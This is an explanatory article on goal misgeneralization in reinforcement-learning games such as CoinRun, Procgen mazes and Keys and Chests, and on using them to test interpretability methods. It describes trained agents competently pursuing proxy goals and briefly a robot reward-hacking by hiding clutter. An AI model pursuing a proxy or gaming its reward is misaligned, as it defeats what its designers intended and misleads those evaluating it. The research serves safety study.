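# Reinforcement-learning environments with confounded goals as tests of interpretability methods

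## Why an agent's reward does not reveal its goal

CoinRun is a simple video game in which a character runs and jumps past saws, chasms and roaming enemies to reach a coin. The character starts at the far left of each level, and the coin is at the far right. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues introduced the game as a test for artificial agents in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on levels like these until it finished them reliably, then moved the coin. The agent still dodged the enemies and cleared the chasms, but it mostly ran past the coin to the end of the level.

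The reward was correct, since the agent earned points only for touching the coin. But in training, running to the right-hand end always meant touching the coin too. This overlap makes such games interesting for interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a trained neural network and why it behaves as it does. Some methods are said to identify an agent's goal from its network, its explanations or its behaviour. Researchers usually can't check this because they have no independent knowledge of the goal. A game in which the coin can be moved away from the right-hand end gives them something to check against, though exactly what it gives them must be stated carefully.

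### How the agent learns

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The reward is a number that code computes as the agent acts. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a cleaning robot that gains reward for putting a mug in the sink and loses some for breaking it. The CoinRun code that Langosco and colleagues used simply gives 10 points for the coin and 0 for everything else.

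The agent is a neural network that takes in a 64-by-64-pixel image of the game and produces two outputs. The policy, or actor, gives a probability for each available action, and the program samples the next move from those probabilities. The value function, or critic, gives a single number that estimates the reward still to come, with later reward counting for less. *Understanding RL Vision* (Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), which analyzed a CoinRun agent, used a discount of 0.999 per time step. At that rate, a 10-point coin 50 steps away is worth about 9.5 points now, and one 500 steps away is worth about 6.1. Since the coin is the only reward in the game, the critic in effect estimates the chance of finishing the level, discounted for delay.

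Most agents in this field learn through proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). The algorithm alternates between letting the agent play with its current policy and comparing the resulting returns with the critic's predictions. The difference, called the advantage, measures how much better or worse an action turned out than expected. PPO then makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, and moves the critic's estimates towards the observed returns.

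PPO also keeps each round of changes small. Write A for the advantage of an action and r for its new probability divided by its old one. The algorithm maximizes the average of

min( r·A, clip(r, 1−ε, 1+ε)·A ),

where "clip" holds r between the two limits and ε is a small number such as 0.2. Suppose the agent jumped at some point with probability 0.30 and the jump went well. Raising that probability to 0.36 improves the objective. Raising it further in the same round gains nothing.

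PPO uses the reward only as numbers attached to steps the agent actually took, with no description of what the reward is for. If two ways of playing earn the same rewards, no term in PPO favours the one the designer intended. The critic shapes the policy during training but does not choose moves afterwards, so the critic and the policy can come to favour different things, as Langosco and colleagues found in CoinRun.

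The network processes the picture through a stack of convolutional layers before producing its outputs. Each layer slides small pattern detectors across its input, and each detector produces a grid of numbers, called a channel, with high values where its pattern occurs. Later layers take the grids from earlier ones as input, so their channels can respond to whole objects. In the third of five such layers, Hilton and colleagues found combinations of channels that picked out coins, buzzsaws, walls and the edges of boxes. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Mini, Grietzer and colleagues identified 11 channels that track the position of a piece of cheese in a maze.

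A channel that detects coins does not establish that the agent is pursuing coins. The same network has a buzzsaw detector, and nobody supposes that the agent is pursuing buzzsaws. A channel shows that the network detects something, but not how the policy uses that information. Its use by the policy has to be tested separately, which is harder in the agents of Langosco and colleagues because the actor and critic share convolutional layers.

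### Endless levels, one fixed habit

An agent that has seen only a few levels can memorize them. To prevent this, designers use procedural generation, in which a program builds each level from a random number, so new levels practically never run out. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) introduced Procgen, a suite of sixteen such games. They include CoinRun and two others that researchers later adapted to study goals: Maze, in which a mouse looks for cheese, and Heist, in which the player collects keys to open locks.

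Training on more levels greatly improves an agent's performance on levels it has not seen. In one pair of training runs by Hilton and colleagues, an agent trained on 100 CoinRun levels completed 99.96% of those but only 62% of new ones. An agent trained on 100,000 levels completed 99.6% of those and 99.3% of new ones. Langosco and colleagues also trained on 100,000 levels, so memorizing a few routes cannot explain their agent's behavior.

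CoinRun's level generator varies the platforms, crates and obstacles but always puts the coin at the end of the level. An agent trained on a hundred thousand levels can therefore learn to jump over saws, but none of those levels distinguishes the goal of getting the coin from the goal of reaching the end.

### Two goals, one score

The **intended goal** is what training gives reward for, here reaching the coin. A **proxy goal** coincides with the intended goal in training, and an agent can pursue it instead, here by reaching the right-hand end. A level is **confounded** if the two goals earn the same or nearly the same reward, and **distinguishing** if they call for different behaviour.

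Two imaginary agents play ten confounded levels, both skilled enough never to die. One heads for the coin wherever it is, and the other heads for the right-hand end and ignores coins. Each touches the coin in all ten levels and collects 100 points, and ten thousand more levels of the same kind would leave them tied. An eleventh level would separate them if its coin sat on a high ledge near the start, well off the route to the right. The coin-seeker would climb the ledge and reach eleven coins, while the other agent would run by underneath and stay at ten. If the coin instead lay on the floor in the middle of the route, both agents would touch it and remain tied.

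Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) formalize this idea in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. They call a level "non-distinguishing" if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the intended one. The converse need not hold, because training could push the agent away from the proxy only if pursuing the proxy reduced its reward for the intended goal.

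Pursuing the proxy must also lose enough reward for training to rule it out. Their example is a mouse whose cheese is usually in the corner of a maze. If the total reward in each maze is scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and the cheese is elsewhere in one maze out of a thousand, a mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.001 on average. Real training stops short of the best possible score, and if it tolerates a shortfall of 0.001, the corner-going mouse is an acceptable result. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that when the share of levels that distinguish the goal from the proxy is no larger than the shortfall training tolerates, some policy passes as nearly optimal and still pursues the proxy after deployment. The definition of a confounded level therefore includes levels where the two goals earn "nearly the same reward".

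*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) calls a training environment ambiguous between two goals if both have the same optimal policies everywhere in training. If the training method could return any agent that is fully capable in training, and the goals diverge badly outside it, then the method could return an agent that pursues the wrong goal outside training.

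Both mathematical results show that the reward does not determine the agent's goal, but they do not show which goal the agent will learn, or that it will be the wrong one. In practice, training favors some goals over others because networks learn some patterns more readily. For example, "keep going right" may be easier to learn than "find the small yellow disc".

### Competent, well paid, or neither

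The CoinRun agent showed **goal misgeneralization**, in which an agent stays competent in new levels but pursues a goal other than the intended one. Two other kinds of failure look superficially similar.

An agent that fails in a new environment may have lost its competence, or it may be competently pursuing the wrong goal. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that failed in both ways. It had learned to visit coloured spheres in the correct order by following an expert partner around a three-dimensional world. When the researchers turned its view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing sensible. When they instead replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed that partner, avoiding every obstacle but losing points. Only the second result is goal misgeneralization, because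 the agent could still navigate. The CoinRun agent's failure is also goal misgeneralization, since an agent that had lost its competence would have fallen into a chasm long before the end of the level.

The other is a badly chosen reward. Dharna and colleagues imagine a designer who wants a tidy house and rewards the robot for reducing *visible* clutter. The robot could then stuff things into the wrong cupboards and under the tables, and it would score well because the designer rewarded the wrong thing. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes this pattern, reward hacking, as doing well on a proxy reward and poorly on the true one. "Proxy" there means the designer's imperfect stand-in, not a goal that the agent picks up despite a correct reward. Langosco and colleagues distinguish the two cases by how much of the training reward the agent collects. The tidying robot collects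 plenty, whereas the CoinRun agent collects little once the coin moves.

### What a method's answer should match

A CoinRun agent was rewarded in training for getting the coin, the coin was at the right-hand end of the training levels, and the trained agent heads for the right-hand end. These three facts are easy to confuse. Anyone can confirm the first two by reading the game's code before training begins. The third is not in the code, so researchers have to infer it from what the agent does.

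Suppose an interpretability method examines the network and answers "coin". If we grade answers against the reward, this one counts as correct, but so would the answer of a method that copied the reward function without examining the network, and both would be wrong about this agent. Grading against the coinciding feature is no better, because a method could answer "right-hand end" every time by assuming that agents always learn the wrong goal. Some agents don't. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels made their agents much more likely to go for it. We can use a confounded environment to identify a wrong goal that an agent could learn, but not to establish whether a given agent has learned it.

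So a claim about a trained agent's goal can be scored only against the goal the agent pursues. The standard for scoring is a **reference label**, which is the goal that researchers assign to the agent based on its behaviour in distinguishing levels. Each trained agent needs its own label, even if another agent was trained on the same game.

Different groups assign such labels in different ways, but all of them use the agent's behaviour. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) put two objects in a maze, let the agent play 100 episodes, and count how often it reaches each object first. They do this for 276 pairs of objects, which gives much more detail than a test that moves a single coin.

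A test level distinguishes only between the goals it was built to tell apart, so a goal label can still fit several goals. Moving the coin separates "reach the coin" from "reach the right-hand end", but it does not separate "reach the right-hand end" from "keep moving right" or "get to the tall wall where the level stops". Langosco and colleagues recognised this and needed further levels to find evidence favouring "keep moving right" over "get to the tall wall".

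A label also describes only the agent's behaviour. Shah and colleagues state that behaviour can be consistent with a goal even if the network has no internal representation of one, and that several goals may fit the same behaviour. The label therefore cannot confirm a method's claim to have located a stored goal inside the network, but it can provide evidence against that claim. If the supposed goal is the coin and the agent keeps running past coins it could easily have reached, the claim is wrong about what the agent pursues, however clearly the coin shows up in the channels.

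## The four original environments and what agents did in them

Researchers were proposing games with two coinciding goals by 2019, but no one trained agents in them until 2021, when Koch, Langosco and colleagues used four such games in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They called the result an "objective robustness failure". A revised version, with Langosco as first author, appeared the next year as *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*.

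All four environments are modified Procgen games. They differ mainly in what coincides with the reward, and the training is nearly the same in each. The agent learns by PPO on 100,000 generated levels for 200 million time steps, which took about 30 hours on one graphics processor. Its network takes a single frame as input and has no memory of earlier ones.

| Environment | Training levels | Test levels | Goals that fit the training | What the agent did in the test |
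|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Coin at the right-hand end | Coin at a random spot | Reach the coin, or get to the right-hand end | Ran to the end, touching the coin only if it was in the way |
| Maze I | Cheese in the top-right corner | Cheese at a random spot | Reach the cheese, or get to the corner | Went to the corner |
| Maze II | One yellow line at a random spot | A yellow gem and a red line | Reach yellow things, or reach lines | Reached the yellow gem in 89% of 102 trials |
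| Keys and Chests | Twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Open chests, or collect keys | Went out of its way to collect every key |

### CoinRun and the coins an agent gets by accident

In *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures*, jbkjr and Langosco (2021) put the network published by Hilton and colleagues into the modified game to see whether only their own agent ran past the coin. That network also ignored the coin and headed for the end of the level, unless it happened to run into the coin.

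An agent running from one end of a level to the other passes over much of the ground where a coin could lie, so across many levels it will collect many coins without pursuing them. The **accidental pickup rate** is how often this happens, and without it a count of collected coins is very weak evidence of the agent's goal.

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) retrained the standard *CoinRun* agent with the coin always at the right-hand end, then tested it on 50,000 new levels with randomly placed coins. The agent got the coin in 59.13% of them. That rate is weak evidence that it was going for the coin, because a script that takes no input from the game and picks at random between moving right, jumping right, and moving right and down got the coin in 55.50% of levels.

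The trained agent's lead of 3.63 percentage points could come from skill alone rather than any interest in coins. A script that runs blindly into a saw never reaches the coins further on, while a skilled runner does and picks up more of them by accident. Armstrong and colleagues thought this explanation plausible and checked it by looking at individual levels. In one, the agent jumps up and down against the right-hand wall indefinitely while the coin lies in plain view behind the agent. The coin's visibility matters because a network without memory could hardly be expected to return to a coin that had left the screen.

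A better baseline uses the same agent but hides the coin. Shah and colleagues tested their own CoinRun agent in levels where the coin was invisible but still gave reward when touched. The agent kept its usual skill at staying alive and earned nearly the same reward as when it could see the coin, so the coins it did collect were accidents. Langosco and colleagues also used an invisible-coin baseline in the published version of their paper. Pickup rates from different papers are not directly comparable, though. Armstrong and colleagues note that their score for the standard agent is quite different from the earlier one, and that one of the earlier paper's authors attributed this to a different baseline while accepting their scoring method as reasonable.

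A coin-seeking agent's score would also be a useful baseline, since it won't be 100%. Some agents die on the way. Armstrong and colleagues provide one such comparison using ACE, their company's proprietary method. ACE worked out two candidate reward functions from the training levels and some unrewarded play in the new ones. A person then picked the right candidate from a pair of pictures, and the agent trained on it for another 100,000 steps. It then got the coin in 71.70% of levels, and it turned back for the coin in the level where the standard agent stayed at the wall. A better coin-seeker might well score higher. Still, the two kinds of agent differ by about 13 points on this measure, and with only 100 test levels for each agent, a gap of that size would be barely twice its standard error.

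Each level with a randomly placed coin is a rather weak test. Placing the coin out of the agent's way would separate the two goals in far fewer levels, because the agent would almost never pick it up by accident. Langosco and colleagues also used levels with a permeable end wall to tell "keep moving right" from "get to the tall wall", and the agent ran straight through the wall.

### How little it takes to change the goal

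If the failure comes from the coin's fixed position, moving the coin in some training levels should prevent it. Koch and colleagues trained agents with the coin placed at random in 0, 1, 2, 5 or 10% of levels, and tested all of them in levels where its position was always random. They separately counted how often the agents died or got stuck and how often they reached the end without getting the coin.

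The agent missed the coin less often as the share of training levels with randomly placed coins rose, and a surprisingly small share had a large effect. In a comment on the blog post by jbkjr and Langosco, adamShimi pointed out that a 2% share cut the frequency of this failure to about a third. With 100,000 training levels, 2% is about 2,000 levels, and in the other 98,000 the agent still had no reason to prefer the coin to the wall.

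The same commenter also noticed that agents died or got stuck more often. The suggested explanation was that, before the network has the skill to do anything more complicated, a few randomly placed coins teach it that running right is not enough. This is a guess, but a reasonable one, because fetching a coin from a ledge is harder than running past underneath.

Shah and colleagues broke the link in a different way when they repeated the experiment in 2022. They also used a different learning algorithm, V-MPO, and a network with memory, drew on about a hundred million levels, and averaged over ten training runs with 1,000 test episodes each. When the coin was always at the end during training, they got the same failure. Videos on their website show the agent passing the coin, still dodging monsters, and then earning nothing until time runs out.

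They then widened the range of positions where the coin could appear in training. Spreading coins over the last 20% of the level was enough to produce an agent that fetched the coin wherever it was, including in the first 80%, where it had never seen one. Their generator placed coins in steps of 10% of the level's length, so "the last 20%" means only the end of the level and the two steps before it.

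In the sweep by Koch and colleagues, unusually placed coins are rare but can be anywhere, whereas in the replication they are common but never far from the wall. Either kind moves the agent towards the intended goal, so the wrong goal in CoinRun is fragile, and a level generator that occasionally places the coin a few tiles short of the wall might spoil the experiment without anyone noticing. This fragility is mostly useful for testing interpretability methods, because researchers can train two agents on almost the same levels and get different goals, which exposes a method that infers the goal only from the game's design.

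The 2% figure is not a general threshold, however. Abdel Sadek and colleagues built simplified grid versions of the two mazes and of Keys and Chests, and varied the share of distinguishing levels from 0.001% to 10%. Under ordinary training, the wrong goal persisted in their versions of Maze I and of Keys and Chests until that share reached about 10%. In their version of Maze II, about 1% was enough. The failing agents still did well in confounded levels and scored well on the proxy goal in distinguishing ones, so poor navigation alone does not explain their low rewards.

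### Maze I, where the proxy is a place

For Maze I, Koch and colleagues trained a mouse in a version of Procgen's Maze where the cheese was always in the top-right corner. They then tested it in the original game, where the cheese is placed at random, and the mouse ignored the cheese and went to the corner.

Accidental pickups are easier to deal with here than in CoinRun. The generator uses Kruskal's algorithm, which builds mazes without loops, so there is exactly one route between any two squares. If the cheese lies on the mouse's route to the corner, the mouse will walk over it whatever its goal, so the level can't show which goal it has. If the cheese lies off that route, the paths to the cheese and the corner split at some square, and the mouse has to take one or the other. A researcher can sort the levels into these two groups before the agent moves.

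Koch and colleagues suggested that the network went to the corner because, as in CoinRun, it preferred a goal that is simple in terms of its actions, such as moving as far right as possible, to one that depends on recognizing an object. They grouped the two environments as "action space proxies". In the comments on the post by jbkjr and Langosco, adamShimi objected that getting to the corner of a maze is much more complicated than always moving right. The objection seems correct. A mouse that only moves up and right will end up in a dead end, so the network has to find a path to the corner much as it would to the cheese. The published version separates the two cases, calling the CoinRun proxy a direction and the Maze I proxy a location.

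The distinction affects what an interpretability method should look for. A preference for a direction could be little more than a constant bias towards one action, adjusted for obstacles, whereas an agent has to combine a preference for a location with some information about the walls, since the right first move may be down or left.

Langosco and colleagues also trained agents with the cheese placed in progressively larger regions, from the corner square alone up to a region of size 16. The larger the region, the less often the mouse ignored the cheese in the test. Agents trained between these extremes sometimes went for the cheese and sometimes for the corner. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues later analyzed one of these agents, which was trained with the cheese in a 5×5 corner.

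Neither "cheese" nor "corner" is an adequate reference label for an agent like that. Abdel Sadek and colleagues used a more informative format for their version of the maze, in which the training corner is at the top left. They fixed the walls and the mouse's starting square, made 122 copies of the level with the cheese in a different place in each, and coloured every square by the reward the agent earned when the cheese was there. Some agents that mostly fetched the cheese had blind spots, positions where they failed to collect it. A single success rate would not show these blind spots, but a method meant to explain when the agent goes for the cheese should predict them.

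### Maze II, where neither choice is wrong

In CoinRun and Maze I, the agent could be pursuing either an object or a position. Maze II tests colour against shape instead. In the published version, the mouse earns its reward by touching a yellow line, which is placed at random in the maze so that position is not a cue. The test mazes contain a yellow gem and a red line, so the mouse can match either the colour or the shape of its original target. It went to the yellow gem in 89% of 102 trials. The mouse occasionally got stuck in a corner, so the remaining 11 or so trials may not all have been choices of the red line.

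Papers describe the objects differently. The 2021 version by Koch and colleagues has a yellow gem in training, then a yellow star and a red gem in testing. Abdel Sadek and colleagues describe the same experiment with a yellow diamond in training, then a red diamond and a yellow diagonal line in testing. The discrepancy matters little because in every account the agent chooses the object with the familiar colour over the one with the familiar shape, but anyone reusing the environment should check which objects the code actually draws.

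Calling the result goal misgeneralization is a little odd, because training rewarded the agent for yellow lines and the test contains none. Koch and colleagues call the preference for colour undesirable only on the assumption that the designer wanted an agent that collects gems. If the designer had wanted one that collects yellow things, the same behaviour would count as a success.

This is useful for testing interpretability methods, though, because the learned goal is hard to guess. It can't be inferred from the reward function, since "yellow line" fits both answers, and neither goal is obviously wrong, whereas CoinRun has an obviously wrong goal to guess. Someone who has read that these agents prefer colour could guess that, but not safely, because other researchers later found that retraining with a different random seed can change the preference.

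The preference also depends on how the game presents its objects. In *Cheese on a Dish*, the grid version by Abdel Sadek and colleagues, the cheese and dish are on the same square in training but on different squares in the test, and only the cheese gives a reward. The agent's input is a stack of yes-or-no grids, one for each kind of thing, so neither object has a natural advantage in colour or shape. To get a clearer failure, they supplied the dish's position six times and the cheese's once. Making one cue more prominent is a convenient way to steer an agent towards a known proxy, but the resulting failure is weak evidence of which goals agents would learn without that steering.

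### Keys and Chests, where the proxy is a means

Keys and Chests takes place in a maze adapted from Heist. Walking over a key adds it to the agent's inventory but earns no reward. Walking over a chest while holding a key opens the chest, uses up the key and earns the reward.

The training levels have twice as many chests as keys. An agent that concentrates on finding keys does well there, because it can turn nearly every key into a reward and chests are never far away. The test levels have twice as many keys as chests, so at least half the keys are useless. Koch and colleagues report that the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. The game displays the keys the agent holds in the top-right corner of the screen, and the agent occasionally spent the rest of the episode trying to reach those.

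They describe the learned goal as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. The agent apparently treats keys as an end rather than a means of opening chests. They attribute this partly to keys turning up more often than rewards, which gives the agent more frequent signs of progress to learn from. For CoinRun, they proposed a different mechanism, based on simple actions.

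The environment with keys and chests is a nice demonstration, but it gives the least clear label of the four because the proxy goal includes "sometimes visiting chests". In CoinRun, an agent can collect every reward in training just by trying to reach the right-hand end. Here, an agent that sought only keys, and opened chests only when it happened to run into them, would generally miss some of the training reward. The proxy must therefore include some interest in chests, but it is unclear how much. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest formalizing it as a reward of 1−η for each key and η for each chest, where η lies between 0 and 1. This defines a family of goals that differ in how long a detour a key is worth.

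An agent whose only goal is to open chests will also make detours for keys, and sometimes it should do so before opening a chest it could already open. Suppose it holds one key and stands 10 steps from a chest, with a second chest 2 steps beyond that and another key 2 steps away in the opposite direction. If it fetches the key first, it opens the chests at steps 14 and 16. If it goes straight to the nearer chest and then comes back for the key, it opens them at steps 10 and 36. With a discount of 0.999 per step, the first plan is worth about 1.972 chests and the second about 1.957. An observer who saw the agent turn away from a chest to pick up a key could easily conclude that collecting keys was one of its goals, even though the detour is the better way to open chests.

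In the other mazes, the best behaviour for the intended goal is the shortest path. In the keys-and-chests maze, it is harder to find. For levels with 3 keys and 10 chests, or 10 keys and 3 chests, Abdel Sadek and colleagues used a program to compare 21,600 possible orders of collection and find the best achievable reward. They class the levels with few keys as only "approximately" non-distinguishing, and those with many keys as only mostly distinguishing. In some layouts, for instance, all ten keys lie along the shortest path through the chests, so an agent can collect them all without a detour.

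They wrote that it is "difficult to define a proxy goal" for this environment. In the other two, they could measure whether agents pursued the proxy by counting visits to the corner or the dish. Here they reported the average number of keys the agent was carrying. Agents can open at most three chests in the test levels, so an agent that carries more than three keys is probably giving keys too much priority.

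That measure detects excessive collecting but does not show why the agent collects. In the comments on the post by jbkjr and Langosco, adamShimi proposed another reading of the original result, in which the agent collects all the keys and then opens all the chests. On this view, the agent has the right goal but an inefficient plan, which would have worked well enough in training because the few keys there took little time to collect.

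The reported behaviour fits this reading about as well as the official one. An agent following the plan would collect every key before opening the last chests. It would also fixate on the inventory if it mistook the displayed keys for uncollected ones, because it would never move on to opening chests. The plan reduces the agent's discounted reward only slightly. If collecting surplus keys delays three chests from steps 20, 30 and 40 to steps 60, 70 and 80, the loss is about 4%.

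One result in the published version seems to count against it. Average reward was much lower in the many-key levels than in the training levels, whereas an agent that eventually opened every chest should lose little reward. But an agent with the right goal and a slow plan could run out of time or spend the episode chasing its own inventory. The average would also be low if the test levels had fewer chests to open.

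More targeted levels could narrow this down. For example, a level could give the agent one key and place a chest one step off its route to a distant second key. An agent that strictly puts keys first should walk past the chest, while one that values both objects should usually stop and open it. Until someone runs such tests on a particular agent, it isn't fair to mark a method wrong for giving "chests" as that agent's goal, or right for giving "keys".

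## Whether the same training always gives the same goal

If every network trained in Maze II preferred yellow things, researchers could label the environment once and reuse the label. Otherwise, they would have to test each network. Finding out whether retraining can change the preference takes a large number of agents, and the original Maze II was too slow for that.

In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) built a simpler version in which one training run took about 40 minutes of GPU time instead of 40 hours. They trained more than 1,000 agents in it and tested them on over 10 million episodes.

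### The line that disappeared

They began with the original code and found a flaw that could hide the line or the gem from the network. The game draws each level at 512 by 512 pixels, then shrinks it to 64 by 64 for the network. In the largest mazes, this leaves each square only two or three pixels wide, and a thin line can vanish. In a sample of 100 levels, the line was invisible in about half and the gem in about 20%.

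This weakens the original finding that the mouse prefers the yellow gem to the red line. If the two objects vanish independently of each other, the mouse sees both in only 40% of levels, the gem alone in another 40%, the line alone in 10% and neither in 10%. A mouse with no preference, which went to the visible object when there was only one and otherwise chose at random, would reach the gem first in about 65% of levels. The original figure of 89% is well above that, so the flaw probably doesn't explain the whole result, but it makes the preference look stronger than it was.

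The yellow line was often invisible during training too, so the mouse may have learned a search routine, such as following the left-hand wall, for levels where it saw no target. The drawings also had smaller problems. The yellow line and the yellow gem were slightly different shades, and the red line had a few yellow pixels.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek redrew the objects in pure colours and used a 5-by-5 maze without dead ends, so that neither object could block the way to the other. They tested each agent on the same 1,000 new levels and recorded which object it reached first. They also recorded how many steps it took, since a trained agent needs about 4 and a random one about 96.

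One experiment measured the accidental pickup rate by giving an agent a yellow line and an invisible second object. The agent stepped on the invisible object first about 20% of the time, so an agent that reaches one object first in 80% of levels in this maze may not be pursuing the other at all.

### From yellow things to a colour channel

The first 100 agents differed only in their random seed, the number that sets a network's starting weights and the levels it trains on. All of them learned to reach a yellow line. When given a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, most of them strongly preferred the gem, as in the original experiment. Several had no preference, though they navigated just as well.

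Ramanauskas and Şimşek then replaced the red line with a green one. Many of the agents now went to the line, although an agent that pursues yellow things should still choose the gem. A preference for lines doesn't explain this either, because most of the 100 agents had chosen the gem when the line was red.

The explanation they propose starts with how the picture reaches the network. It arrives as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue, and there is no grid for yellow. A pure yellow object is bright in the red and green grids and dark in the blue one. An agent trained on a yellow line can therefore find it through either red or green, and the reward is the same both ways. Imagine one agent that uses only the red grid and another that uses only the green:

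| Test | What the red-grid agent can see | What the green-grid agent can see |
|---|---|---|
| Red line and yellow gem | Both | Only the gem |
| Green line and yellow gem | Only the gem | Both |
| Red line and green line | Only the red line | Only the green line |

In the first test, the green-grid agent goes to the gem because it can't see the line, and an observer would conclude that it likes yellow. In the second test it can see both objects, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek think the green-grid agents are the ones that chose the green line. Brightness in the green grid can't fully explain that choice, because pure yellow and pure green are equally bright there. An agent that responded only to brightness in that grid would be indifferent, so if the green-grid agent reliably picks the line, shape must also affect its choice.

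The maze's background textures might explain why the red and green lines gave such different results, since the textures' colours are unevenly spread across the three grids. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained another 100 agents on plain black backgrounds, and the results for the two lines became much more alike. They then offered these agents a red line and a green line. About as many preferred red as green, and many had no strong preference, which suggests that they used both grids.

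If the choice of grid drives the original result, agents that prefer green lines to red ones should also prefer the yellow gem to the red line. A regression across the 100 agents supported this, with the agents' choices between the two lines accounting for 56% of the variation in their choices between the gem and the red line (R² = 0.56). That is a large share given that the test with two lines contained nothing yellow, but Ramanauskas and Şimşek had expected a closer fit.

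Some results don't fit the idea that an agent finds its goal by looking at a single color grid. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem. If it had looked only at the green grid, it would have seen the gem and missed the red line, so it had apparently learned something about shape. In another experiment, researchers trained 100 agents to reach a red line on a black background, where only the red grid shows the target. They expected no goal misgeneralization, since the agents had only one grid to use. But when the agents were offered a yellow line and a red gem, about half pursued each, and the researchers could not explain why.

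The colour grid is a partial explanation, but a better one than either of the original candidates, "yellow things" and "lines". A fair label for many of these agents would be something like "goes to what is bright in the green grid, and prefers lines when it can see both". Nobody would have listed that as a possible goal before training. The original test would have passed a method that answered "yellow", which is wrong for such an agent, and might have failed one that correctly identified the green grid, because that answer wasn't on the list.

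### One agent in 512

Ramanauskas and Şimşek also looked for rare preferences. They trained 512 agents to reach a white line on a black background, where all three grids show the target, and tested each agent on 11 pairs of objects.

Exactly one of the 512 agents strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while still navigating well. With 1,000 levels per pair, the standard error of a measured preference is at most 1.6 percentage points, so sampling error in the tests does not explain this result. Two other agents did not prefer the white line they had trained on to a yellow one, apparently because they ignored the blue grid. Another did worse than random movement when both lines were pure red, green or blue.

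The researchers found these agents by searching a large set of results for oddities, so the agents provide little evidence of how common any one oddity is. They do show that it is risky to label an agent's goal based on other agents trained the same way. If one agent in 512 has an unusual goal, a researcher who tests ten agents from the same recipe has about a 98% chance of missing it.

### How earlier training shapes the goal

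Brown and Young varied the training. Their objects are crosses, diamonds, pluses and rings in red, blue or black, which makes 12 combinations. They trained a separate agent to reach each one, then trained copies of each agent further, each copy on one of the eight red or black objects. That gave 108 agents, 12 with one stage of training and 96 with two. They later added 190 agents that had trained with a distractor, a second object that gives no reward, for a total of 298. The tests also included a new colour, green, and two new shapes.

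An agent might choose inconsistently between objects it has never seen together, in which case asking what it prefers would make little sense. To check, Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, using the Elo system from chess. If two objects have scores V_A and V_B, the predicted chance that the agent chooses A over B is

1 / (1 + 10^(−(V_A − V_B)/400)).

If A leads by 200 points, the agent should choose it about 76% of the time. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the preferred object in 89.73% of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties.

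Training did not require this consistency, since the agents never had to choose between most of these objects. The consistency means that an agent's reference label can be a ranking, which is more informative than a single word. The ranking still describes only behaviour, since an agent that went to whatever was brightest in the green grid could also have a consistent ranking.

On average, the agents generalized more by shape than by colour, apparently the reverse of the Maze II result, but this varied a lot between agents. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred other crosses to other red things, while one trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red things and had only a weak preference for diamonds. Crosses had the strongest effect of any feature and black had the weakest. The walls were also black, so the colour was a poor way to find a target.

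Several differences between the experiments could explain the conflict. In the original Maze II, the objects often shrank to a few pixels, which left little shape to learn, whereas Brown and Young drew theirs 16 pixels wide. Object size can't be the full explanation, because Ramanauskas and Şimşek's simplified maze also kept the shapes visible. The colours differed too. Yellow shares one grid with red and another with green, while Brown and Young's red, blue and green each have a grid to themselves. Brown and Young also used a different network, and they note that convolutional networks often favour shape over colour. No one has varied these factors one at a time, so it isn't safe to assume that a new agent will prefer either colour or shape.

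Earlier goals also survived later training. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still valued blue things and diamonds, although the second stage rewarded neither. When the two targets shared a feature, training on the first could limit what the agent learned from the second. An agent trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross came to value red even more, but valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross. It could already find the new target by its colour, so it had less need to learn the shape.

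Two agents that go through the same final stage of training can end up with different preferences because their earlier training differed. A researcher who knows only the latest reward function could therefore miss part of an agent's goal.

### Predicting preferences without opening the network

Brown and Young's method for predicting these preferences, **latent policy gradients**, replaces the network with ten numbers that change during a simulated training run. There are as many numbers as colours and shapes in the tests. The method combines them into a value for each object, v. If an agent can choose between objects a and b, the predicted chance that it reaches a first is

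e^(v_a) / (e^(v_a) + e^(v_b) + 1),

where the 1 stands for reaching neither.

To simulate a stage of training, a program repeatedly adjusts the ten numbers to make the rewarded object a more likely choice. An extra term favours some randomness, which stops the object's value from growing without limit. The second stage starts from the numbers the first produced, so earlier goals can persist. A table of weights determines how quickly each colour or shape gains value and how much training on one affects the others. Brown and Young fitted a single set of 57 parameters, including these weights, to all 298 agents, whereas each real network has 4.8 million parameters.

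The fitted weights reproduce the difference between crosses and diamonds if all values start at zero and training runs until they settle. After training on a red cross, a blue cross has about 63% of the red cross's value and a red plus about 29%, so shape matters more than colour. After training on a red diamond, a blue diamond has about 42% of the red diamond's value and a red plus about 73%, so colour matters more.

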